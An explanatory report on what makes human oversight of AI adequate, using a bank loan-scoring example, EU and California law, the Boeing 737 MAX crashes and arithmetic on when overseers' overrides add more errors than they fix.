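# Whose Judgment Counts as Adequate Human Oversight of AI Systems

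## What human oversight is and what it asks of a person

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. Legislators write it into rules for lending, hiring and medicine, and companies cite it when customers ask who checks the system. The idea is older than AI. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and industry spent decades working out how a person can supervise automatic equipment.

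A self-employed carpenter applies to a bank for a €12,000 loan to replace a van. The bank's scoring system uses the application and the carpenter's account history to estimate the chance of default, then displays a recommendation to refuse on a loan officer's screen. The officer looks through the file and either confirms the refusal or grants the loan. The officer is the overseer, the person whose task is to check the system. In other cases, the overseer may be an outside expert or an ordinary user. The carpenter is one of the affected people, who are subject to a system's decisions or bear its consequences, whether or not they use it.

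Suppose the system used last year's income instead of this year's and wrongly refused the loan. An officer who grants it makes a corrective override, which means rejecting an output that is wrong. If the refusal was right and the officer grants the loan anyway because the carpenter made a good impression, the override is detrimental, since it adds an error. At the time, the bank's records look the same in both cases, with an officer overriding the system. In lending, the two are unusually hard to tell apart even later, because a borrower the bank turned down never gets the chance to repay or default.

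*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, defines oversight as a deliberate activity. Someone has to assign the role, train the person who fills it and give it a place in the organisation. A cashier who happens to notice an odd refusal helps the carpenter but is not an overseer in this sense, because the bank could not have counted on the cashier noticing it.

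### Approving, watching and reviewing

The officer in this example has to confirm each decision before it counts. Writers on AI call this arrangement a human "in the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define it causally, as one in which the process produces no decision without the person's contribution, and they compare the person to a gate.

The bank could instead let the system send out decisions by itself while the officer watches and stops any that look wrong. The human is then "on the loop", and Baum and Laux liken this person to a switch, able to redirect a process that otherwise runs without them. An influential scale of automation levels puts approving and vetoing on neighbouring steps. On one, the computer acts if the human approves, and on the next, the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats a change in kind as one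 more increment. Approving and vetoing can feel similar to the officer, but if the officer falls behind, the carpenter is left waiting when decisions need approval, whereas the refusal goes out unchecked when the officer can only veto it.

A bank can also have someone review the system's results every month instead of checking individual decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase "over the loop" for a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Such a review can reveal patterns that no single file shows, for instance that the system refuses self-employed applicants far more often than employees with the same repayment record. But it comes too late for the carpenter, because on Baum and Laux's account a periodic review changes what the system does next and leaves past decisions as they were. For them, oversight happens in real time if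 the decision has not yet taken effect, however many hours have passed. A bank that held back all refusals until a Friday check would therefore still have a person on the loop in real time.

Some people already review AI output after the fact as a regular part of their work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course had an AI learning assistant that 159 students used, and the tutors read anonymised conversations with it and gave feedback on at least five a week. Course staff used that feedback once to update the assistant, so the tutors were raters (people whose judgments of a model's outputs are used to train or grade it) as well as overseers. The tutors never became sure that their interventions made any difference.

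People can also exercise control before the system runs. The bank's credit committee might forbid automatic refusals above a certain sum. Baum and Laux count this as an anticipatory way of being on the loop, provided the committee keeps revising the limit as results come in. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use "human in command" for people who keep final authority over a system and its objectives.

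Kandikatla and Radeljić match the form of oversight to the risk. They want a person in the loop where an error could do serious harm, and a person on the loop where the risk is low. The scheme is easy to apply, but it rests on the assumption that a person who handles every decision also examines it. Baum and Laux reject that assumption. They argue that an officer who confirms four hundred recommendations by reflex is part of the lending process and provides no oversight, while a colleague who monitors the system with the time and authority to step in may protect the loan applicant better. They reserve the word "oversight" for this corrective role, which is stricter than ordinary usage. They concede that one officer can both decide applications and watch for the system's faults. The double role is awkward, though, because the officer is then checking a process that he or she is part of.

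One remedy they offer is to add a second person who is further removed from the individual decisions. Gaube and colleagues extend this to three layers of oversight. In the bank's case, an officer would correct individual decisions in real time, an analyst would monitor the model's accuracy over weeks and retrain it if accuracy drops, and a compliance officer would order changes when complaints suggest a breach of the rules.

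### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Whichever position the loan officer holds, being present achieves little by itself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) identifies four things a person needs to reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. All four are required, and the officer can lose any of them while still at the desk.

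Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much a person needs varies. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough to be able to disregard the output and report problems to the supplier. The loan officer's case is closer to the second, since the officer needs to be able to set the recommendation aside and report the fault to someone. The officer lacks causal power if the "grant" button only files a request that head office ignores, which Sterz and colleagues would call a pseudo-option. But an option can be unattractive and still be real, so an officer who could grant the loan but would annoy a manager by doing so does have causal power, even if other requirements for oversight aren't met.

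Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and how to correct it. The officer isn't expected to follow the mathematics, but access to the inputs can matter as much as understanding the output. If the screen shows a score and the word "refuse" without the income figure behind them, the officer cannot discover that the figure is a year old. The score can also bias the officer's own reading of the file. People who see a high risk estimate first selectively notice whatever agrees with it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. One countermeasure is cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they rely on a machine, for example by having the officer record a decision before the score appears.

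Drunkenness, lack of sleep and a dull enough job can all destroy self-control, the capacity to choose a course of action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Similarly, after ninety sound recommendations in one afternoon, the loan officer may miss the outdated income figure, even though it is on the screen and the override button works. It would be odd to treat that as a purely personal failing, since the bank designed the job.

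The officer also has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. An officer who maliciously refuses applicants because of their surnames fails this condition, but so can one with an ordinary conflict of motives. If the bank pays by the number of files closed, or requires a written report for every override but none for agreement, an officer may see an error and leave it uncorrected. Sterz and colleagues give the reporting duty as an example of how making people accountable could backfire. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a partial remedy of requiring a documented reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the agreements.

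Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility too, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This definition helps in assigning blame when something has gone wrong. A bank that blames the officer for the carpenter's refusal would have to show that the officer could have known of the error and prevented it. Kandikatla and Radeljić adopt the phrase "moral crumple zone" for arrangements in which people near the machine absorb the blame for failures they could not control.

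Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. A competent person knows what to do and can do it, so competence makes the four conditions easier to meet but is not a fifth. Their account is a conceptual analysis, not an experimental finding. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on the context, and they do not try to set one.

### Three meanings of "adequate"

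A bank that calls its oversight adequate may mean that it satisfies the law, reduces harm, or is done by people who are entitled to decide. The same oversight can meet one of these standards and fail another.

European law lets a consumer such as the carpenter request human intervention when a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, this means a clear explanation, a chance to express a point of view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), but member states must put it into national law, and Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported that Spain had missed the deadline. Article 22 of the older General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which the case note *OQ v Land Hessen*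 quotes, also provides for human intervention and a right to contest certain automated decisions. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might reply that an officer signed this one. That reply is riskier since the SCHUFA case, in which, as Baum and Laux point out, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself constitute an automated decision.

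A lender can meet oversight requirements on paper without helping the carpenter. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check an oversight arrangement against the EU AI Act, which classes credit scoring as high-risk. An assessor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained and warned about overtrust, and that there is a stop button. The officer with four hundred reflex confirmations would pass this check. The assessor can instead have overseers work for a set period and see whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly, which the officer would fail to do.

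Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They allow for more and less demanding versions of this standard. In one, the person only takes over when the system breaks down or reaches the limit of its competence. In another, the person catches the system's errors. In a third, the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, so that human and machine together do better than either would alone, which they call synergy. The third version considers right outputs as well as wrong ones because a loan officer who overturned every refusal would catch all the wrongful ones, but would also lend to everyone who could not repay.

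A bank can also reduce harm while breaking the law. Suppose the bank abolishes the officer's post and hires a strong team of analysts, who find the fault with the income figures within a week and correct it for everyone. Wrongful refusals fall, but a borrower who asks for a person to review the file can't get one, and the bank is in breach where the directive is in national law.

Standing means being entitled to a say in a decision, which is different from being competent to judge it. The carpenter has standing, which the law can recognise through a right to express a point of view, but may know nothing about credit models. The analysts have the competence. Suppose they also choose the score below which the bank refuses applicants. A stricter cut-off turns away more people who would have repaid, while a looser one costs the bank money and leaves more borrowers with debts they cannot carry.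 Being good at finding errors gives the analysts no special claim to settle that trade-off on other people's behalf. The bank may think it should decide because its owners' money is at stake, and borrowers may disagree. Catching more errors will not resolve that dispute. Handing the cut-off to a panel of borrowers would not resolve it either, and the panel might miss every wrong figure in the files even if its members had every right to be heard on the cut-off.

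### Bias, culture and the assumed overseer

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Psychologists distinguish two forms. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when the officer confirms the carpenter's refusal because the screen recommended it. An error of omission is missing a problem the machine fails to flag, as when a forged payslip gets through because no fraud warning appeared. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is especially likely with a reliable system, since it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. The opposite is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's output even when it is better than the person's own judgment, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. Aversion tends to make people override the machine in ways that worsen decisions. The same officer can show both at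 different times.

Most psychology studies sample people from populations that are WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. An oversight design based on these studies may not suit a loan officer in Jakarta. Groups may differ, for example, in power distance, which is how far their members accept that power is unequal and defer to those above them. Power distance describes groups, and an individual officer may be far from the average. It could matter if the bank's head office chose the scoring system, because overriding the system may then feel like contradicting head office.

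The assumed overseer is the set of abilities, habits and working conditions that people take for granted, knowingly or not, when they write a rule or design a system for oversight. The bank, for example, might assume someone who understands lending, has ten minutes for each file and will tell a manager that the system is wrong. According to Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, the job typically goes to experts in the subject matter or to people trained in detecting AI failures. The eight statistics tutors were subject experts, advanced students who knew the material, but they rated their understanding of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at an average of 3.25 on a scale of one to five. A bank, regulator or AI developer that relies on human oversight therefore needs to find out which people the arrangement assumes and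 whether the people who do the work resemble them.

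## Finding out what kind of person a rule or design assumes

People who write oversight rules seldom describe the overseer they have in mind. A bank's policy may say only that a loan officer reviews every refusal. To find out what kind of officer the policy assumes, someone has to make a table of everything the officer must notice, understand, decide and do. The table also lists the ability, time and authority each step requires, and any evidence that the people who do the job have all three.

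To correct the carpenter's refusal, which was based on last year's income, the officer must first notice the date of the income figure. This requires a screen that shows the date and enough attention to read it. The officer must then understand that a newer figure could change the score, decide whether the loan is sound, grant it if it is, and report the fault. Granting the loan requires a working button and permission to use it, and reporting the fault requires a colleague who reads fault reports.

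The bank can rule out some assumptions with arithmetic. If the policy allows ten minutes for each file and the officer has ninety files to clear in an afternoon, the work would take fifteen hours. Other assumptions have to be tested. To learn whether the officer notices old income figures, the bank would have to plant some in ordinary files and count how many the officer catches. If nobody can fill in the last column for a step, the bank is guessing about what the officer can do at that step.

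The list should also cover bad days. When a data feed breaks, the officer may face forty wrong refusals at once while customers are calling to complain, and may not have the time and attention that are enough on an ordinary day.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides the oversight of high-risk systems between a provider, who develops the system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer, who uses it professionally. In the loan example, the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to suitable people.

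Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the sensitive uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers.

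The table applies the procedure to both articles. The first two columns paraphrase the law, and the other two list its implicit assumptions and the evidence that would help test them.

| Provision | What the law asks for | What this assumes about the overseer | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(a) | Understanding the system's capacities and limits, monitoring it and dealing with anomalies | Knows where the system tends to fail and stays attentive through uneventful hours | Errors caught late in a normal shift |
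| Article 14(4)(b) | Remaining aware of automation bias | Can keep the bias in mind while working, and relies on the system less as a result | Wrong outputs accepted with and without a warning |
| Article 14(4)(c) | Interpreting the output correctly | Knows what a score means for one applicant | Answers on sample files |
| Article 14(4)(d) | Deciding not to use the system, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output | Has an independent view of the case and dares to act on it | Override records, and how managers treated the staff concerned |
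| Article 14(4)(e) | Intervening in the system or stopping it | Can reach the control in time | Timed drills |
| Article 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, separate confirmation by two people, with some exceptions | The second person does not simply copy the first | Results from pairs who cannot see each other's answers |
| Article 26(2) | Competence, training, authority and support | Works for an employer who will pay for these | Staffing, workload and written powers |

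Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, sort the abilities in Article 14(4) into understanding and acting. The officer also needs time to move from understanding to acting, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets how long an overseer should have for a case. A bank could argue that the "necessary support" in Article 26(2) includes time, but it would have to decide how much.

The provider has to identify the oversight measures before the system goes on sale, when it may know little about where people will use it. A software firm can add a warning for income figures older than six months, but it cannot know that a particular bank will give each officer ninety files. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't require the provider and deployer to work out the oversight measures together before first use, although the provider must monitor the system afterwards and can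 then collect information from deployers. They recommend that the two start talking earlier.

They also find that Article 14 covers technical measures, such as interfaces, at length but does not explicitly mention organisational ones. This could put a disproportionate burden on the individual overseer, whom they call "the last and weakest link". Article 26(3) lets deployers organise their own staff and resources. Corrêa and colleagues argue that this freedom comes with an obligation to specify the overseer's tasks and test them before assigning them to anyone. The Act does not state this obligation, but under their interpretation the bank would have to fill in the last column.

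Harmonised standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply, may eventually settle some of this. The European standards bodies were still drafting them in mid-2025. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the International Organization for Standardization was also preparing guidelines on human oversight, numbered 42105, for all types of organisation.

### The duty to "remain aware"

According to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Article 14(4)(b) appears to be the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. It requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a paragraph in the manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider cannot know that it is without checking whether the paragraph changed anything.

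They criticize the lawmakers for leaving it uncertain whether awareness is an adequate remedy, though they do not claim that it fails. They also object that the Act requires awareness without directly requiring less bias. They argue that if awareness proves insufficient, the requirement of effectiveness would oblige providers and deployers to adopt measures backed by better evidence.

A warning may not do much by itself. Psychologists understand automation bias mainly as misplaced attention. Its suspected causes include tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task and how the interface presents information. Reading about the bias doesn't make an officer less tired. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the bank controls the workload and most of the training, yet Article 14(4)(b) addresses only the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read Article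 26(2) as extending the duty to deployers such as the bank, as far as they control the causes.

Singling out one bias may also encourage the opposite mistake. A provider who wants to be sure of complying with Article 14(4)(b) could make the system express doubt so often that officers start to overturn sound recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the lawmakers may have preferred human errors of this kind to letting a machine effectively make the decisions, but they found no explanation in the Act's drafting history.

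A regulator enforcing the duty would have to show that automation bias had occurred. One wrong confirmation does not show it, because the officer might have misjudged the same file without a computer. Establishing a bias takes many decisions, and re-running them as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, for instance by checking time stamps for signs that an overseer was not paying attention.

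The regulator would also have to know which decisions were right. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research on hiring. A provider declares its system fair as long as the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. By the provider's measure, the overseer should object. But with so few applicants, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer might reasonably consider the process fair. EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics, could lead to a third answer.

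An assumption about people also affects which systems count as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system on the Act's high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". Article 14, including its warning about automation bias, then no longer applies to that system. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system even if its makers meant it only as support.

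Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, and that they cover other biases as well. Companies would then have to keep up with the evidence as it changes. They acknowledge that the evidence on causes and remedies is uncertain.

### Human review in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation already applies to human review. In guidance that Corrêa and colleagues discuss, European data protection authorities ask for a reviewer with "the authority and competence to change the decision", as opposed to a "token gesture". This covers two parts of the procedure, ability and authority, but not time. In a case about airline passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice added that member states must give clear and precise rules to the officials who review automated matches.

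A reviewer may pass this test and still change few decisions. In the SCHUFA case on credit scores, the Court looked at the whole lending process and asked whether the final decision rested decisively on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, by this criterion, a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. A bank whose trained officers understand automation bias could therefore satisfy Articles 14 and 26 and still be making automated decisions under data protection law if those officers nearly always follow the score. It is almost impossible for outsiders to prove whether a human really made a decision.

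California defines adequate human involvement more concretely than Europe does. Its privacy agency finalised regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. California puts these requirements in the regulation itself, whereas in Europe much of the detail comes from guidance and court rulings. In both places, adequate human involvement exempts a decision from the rules on automated decisions, so companies have a motive to claim it. But California sets no minimum review time either, and a company does not have to show that its reviewers catch errors.

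### Twelve assumptions that often fail

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists assumptions that it considers flawed. It illustrates each with a case and groups them by whether they concern the technology, the interaction between people and technology, or human behaviour. The table instead groups them by whether they are mainly about the system, the person or the organisation.

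| Flawed assumption | Mainly about | Case the EDPS gives |
|---|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | System | A Tesla on Autopilot that failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | System | Babylon Health's symptom checker, which missed serious conditions |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Person | Radiologists who read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
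| Explanations improve oversight | Person | Clinicians who chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Operators know what to do | Person | Basque judges and police using a risk score for partner violence |
| Operators are able to do the task | Person | The driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Person | Australian staff processing Robodebt welfare demands |
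| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Organisation | A risk tool at Durham police |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Organisation | Ofqual's exam grades in 2020 |
| Operators have adequate means to override | Organisation | Polish advisers working with a profiling tool for job seekers |
| People and machines work better together | Organisation | The Boeing 737 MAX |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Organisation | IBM's Watson for Oncology |

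By this count, five of the assumptions are about the person, but the employer was partly responsible in several of those cases. The Australian staff had targets that rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy. The Basque judges and police officers often had too little training to interpret the score. The Uber driver was watching a television show, but accident investigators also faulted Uber for relying on a system that did too little to detect and limit such distraction. Hiring more conscientious people would not have fixed the targets or the lack of training.

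The Polish case shows how an override can exist only on paper. Advisers at public job centres could formally change the category an algorithm gave a job seeker, which determined how much support the person received. But they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An assessor who looked only at the software would have concluded that the advisers could override it.

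The radiology study (27 radiologists) and the antidepressant study (220 clinicians) behind this list were experiments. Most of the other cases are accounts of something that went wrong, which cannot establish how often the same assumption holds. The list is therefore more useful for finding gaps in an oversight arrangement than for estimating how large they are.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes was conventional automation, not AI. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. The case is useful here because official reviews described in detail what the designers had assumed about pilots.

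The new model had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. To counteract this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated when a sensor showed too high an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two such sensors, and a high reading from one was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

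Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots to deal with a false activation. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists Boeing's assumptions about how they would respond. Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. They would act immediately to remove the extra force on the control column, and would follow memorised procedures. If the nose-down movement continued, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser", set two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, and trim the aircraft by hand. Boeing told the NTSB that it made these assumptions for all its models. The assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

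Pilots had about four seconds to react to a fault in MCAS, the 737 MAX software that moved the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, traced the figure to guidance for test flights. The guidance often allowed one second for recognising a fault and told test pilots to wait three more before reacting, so that the test would not overstate the aircraft's safety. Manufacturers then seem to have treated the total as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would travel a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

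The JATR team found no studies that supported the figure. The three-second part dated from 1968 or earlier, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even when the pilots expected the event. In FAA studies, private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if they assumed less than one second, so they could use the usual figure without defending it.

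Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement and not the fault that might cause it. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor would also trigger the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator faced neither. Based on these tests and its assumptions, Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". It also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim after each. When Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, it did not update the safety assessment, and the JATR team found no documented safety analysis of the later software.

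On 29 October 2018, the stick shaker started as Lion Air flight 610 lifted off from Jakarta. The left sensor was reading about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's speed and altitude disagreed with the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds, two and a half times as long as Boeing's assumption allowed. The crew trimmed back, and it moved again. This happened more than twenty times in six minutes, until the crew no longer fully countered the movements and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

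Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor was off by 59 degrees. The captain only partly countered the first nose-down movement. After the second, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

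Boeing's assumptions look fragile at each step of the procedure. The crews had to notice the stabiliser moving while the column shook and their instruments disagreed. They had to recognise this as a runaway stabiliser, although the movement stopped and started and Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous one. They had to decide which of several checklists came first. Then they had to restore the trim before using the cutout switches, because turning the trim wheel by hand takes more force the faster the aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim. The simulator syllabus did not specifically teach this. An early draft of the crew manual described MCAS, but the description was removed in early 2016. The EDPS writes that pilots came to distrust MCAS, which is hard to reconcile with a manual that did not mention it.

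Crew performance and training contributed too. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, different pilots had the same fault and landed safely after using the cutout switches. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered new flight manual instructions telling pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew appears not to have done this. In December 2022, the NTSB argued in comments on Ethiopia's investigation that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures of the time.

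Even the crew that landed let MCAS act several times before using the switches, and the problem returned when their captain once turned the electric trim back on. The NTSB found in 2019 that the three crews had responded in three different ways, none of which matched what Boeing had assumed. Boeing had made the pilots' response its main protection against the fault, so it needed to know how ordinary crews with ordinary training would respond, even if better-trained pilots might have saved both aircraft.

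### Testing with representative pilots

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could trigger when they assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It asked the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions and then require manufacturers to use them. It also wanted aircraft to have tools that show the crew which action comes first. The JATR team went further on response times, recommending that manufacturers justify the time they assume for each failure in realistic conditions. It also wanted tests of what happens when pilots do not behave as assumed, and designs that remove a hazard where possible before relying on a person to deal with it.

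Both reviews examined assumptions about pilots, but the JATR team also asked which pilots had taken part in the tests. It found that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA's evaluation pilots were representative of airline pilots. Boeing had assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the previous 737, yet some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX. US airlines could generally hire only pilots with at least 1,500 hours of experience, while some other countries let co-pilots start with a commercial licence and no such minimum. (The section on overseers from different countries covers whether pilots also differ by national culture.) The team recommended that the FAA evaluate training with airline captains and first officers who have a range of experience, and publish the experience of the pilots it used.

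In 2020 the US Congress passed a law ordering a review of assumptions about pilots' responses and requiring the reviewers to consider differences in pilot competence and training around the world. Manufacturers also accept part of the criticism. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, notes that there was no guidance on how to validate the assumptions about crews in a safety assessment. It recommends that the industry create a validation method, use a representative set of pilots, and test most thoroughly where the crew's task is critical or confidence in the assumed response is low.

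## Measuring what overseers catch and what errors they add

A loan officer who checks an AI recommendation can follow right advice, follow wrong advice, reject wrong advice (a corrective override) or reject right advice (a detrimental override). To find out whether the checking helps, the bank has to count all four outcomes, which it can do only for cases where it knows the right decision.

Counting how often officers agree with the system is much easier, but the agreement rate is a poor measure of how good their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow it in two thirds of cases. With that same agreement rate, their final decisions are all right if they reject only wrong recommendations, but right in just a third of cases if they reject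 only right ones.

Agreement doesn't show that the advice had any influence, either. An officer who would have refused the carpenter's loan anyway agrees with the system without relying on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people can tell right AI advice from wrong and act on the difference. Twenty of them used a procedure with more than one step, typically asking people for an answer, showing them the advice, and then letting them revise their answer. This shows which answers the advice changed. Raees and Papangelis also warn against measuring trust instead, since people may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices.

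### The break-even catch rate

Suppose a system decides 10,000 yes-or-no cases and is wrong in 5% of them. Its overseers catch 40% of its errors but also overturn 3% of its correct answers.

| | System right (9,500 cases) | System wrong (500 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer follows the system | 9,215 right decisions | 300 errors remain |
| Overseer overrides the system | 285 errors added | 200 errors fixed |

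The overseers fix 200 errors and add 285, so the number of errors rises from 500 to 585. Detrimental overrides affect only 3% of correct answers, but they outnumber the fixes because the system gives nineteen correct answers for every wrong one.

The override rate would not have revealed the problem. These overseers rejected 485 of the 10,000 outputs, or 4.85%. With that many rejections, the number of remaining errors could have ranged from 15, if every rejection had corrected an error, to 985, if every rejection had introduced one.

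To find the point at which oversight starts to help, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that overseers catch, and *d* the share of its correct answers that they overturn. In every 10,000 cases, the overseers fix 10,000 × *c* × *e* errors and add 10,000 × *d* × (1 − *e*). They break even when the two are equal:

*c* × *e* = *d* × (1 − *e*), and therefore *c* = *d*(1 − *e*)/*e*.

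In the example this gives 0.03 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.57. The overseers must catch more than 57% of the errors to remove more errors than they add, but they catch only 40%. At that catch rate, they would break even if they overturned about 2.1% of the correct answers.

As a system gets better, it becomes harder for people to improve on it. The table keeps the detrimental override rate at 3% and changes only the system's error rate.

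| System's error rate | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 3% | 97% |
| 2% | 147%, which is impossible |

At an error rate of 2%, overseers who caught all 200 errors would still add 294 of their own. So a bank that replaces its scoring system with a more accurate one can't assume that the officers who improved the old system's decisions will improve the new one's.

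The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If an error the overseers fix would have done three times as much harm as one they add, the break-even catch rate falls from 57% to 19%. Someone has to choose that harm ratio, as with the bank's cut-off.

The formula also assumes that there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. When there are more, people can reject an error and replace it with another. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. Participants adopted 77% of its correct suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. For tasks like these, the catch rate should include only the errors that people correct.

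### Used cars and a better display

Few experiments report all four outcomes, but Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) do in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 listings with photographs, technical details and advice from a language model. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the model was right in exactly 75% of cases.

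Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases, with corrective overrides in 9.7% of cases and detrimental overrides in 20.8%. They caught 39% of the model's errors and overturned 28% of its right answers. At that rate of overturning right answers, they would have had to catch 83% of the errors to match the model's accuracy. Participants were right in 61.8% to 66.9% of cases, depending on how the screen presented the advice, while someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right in 75%.

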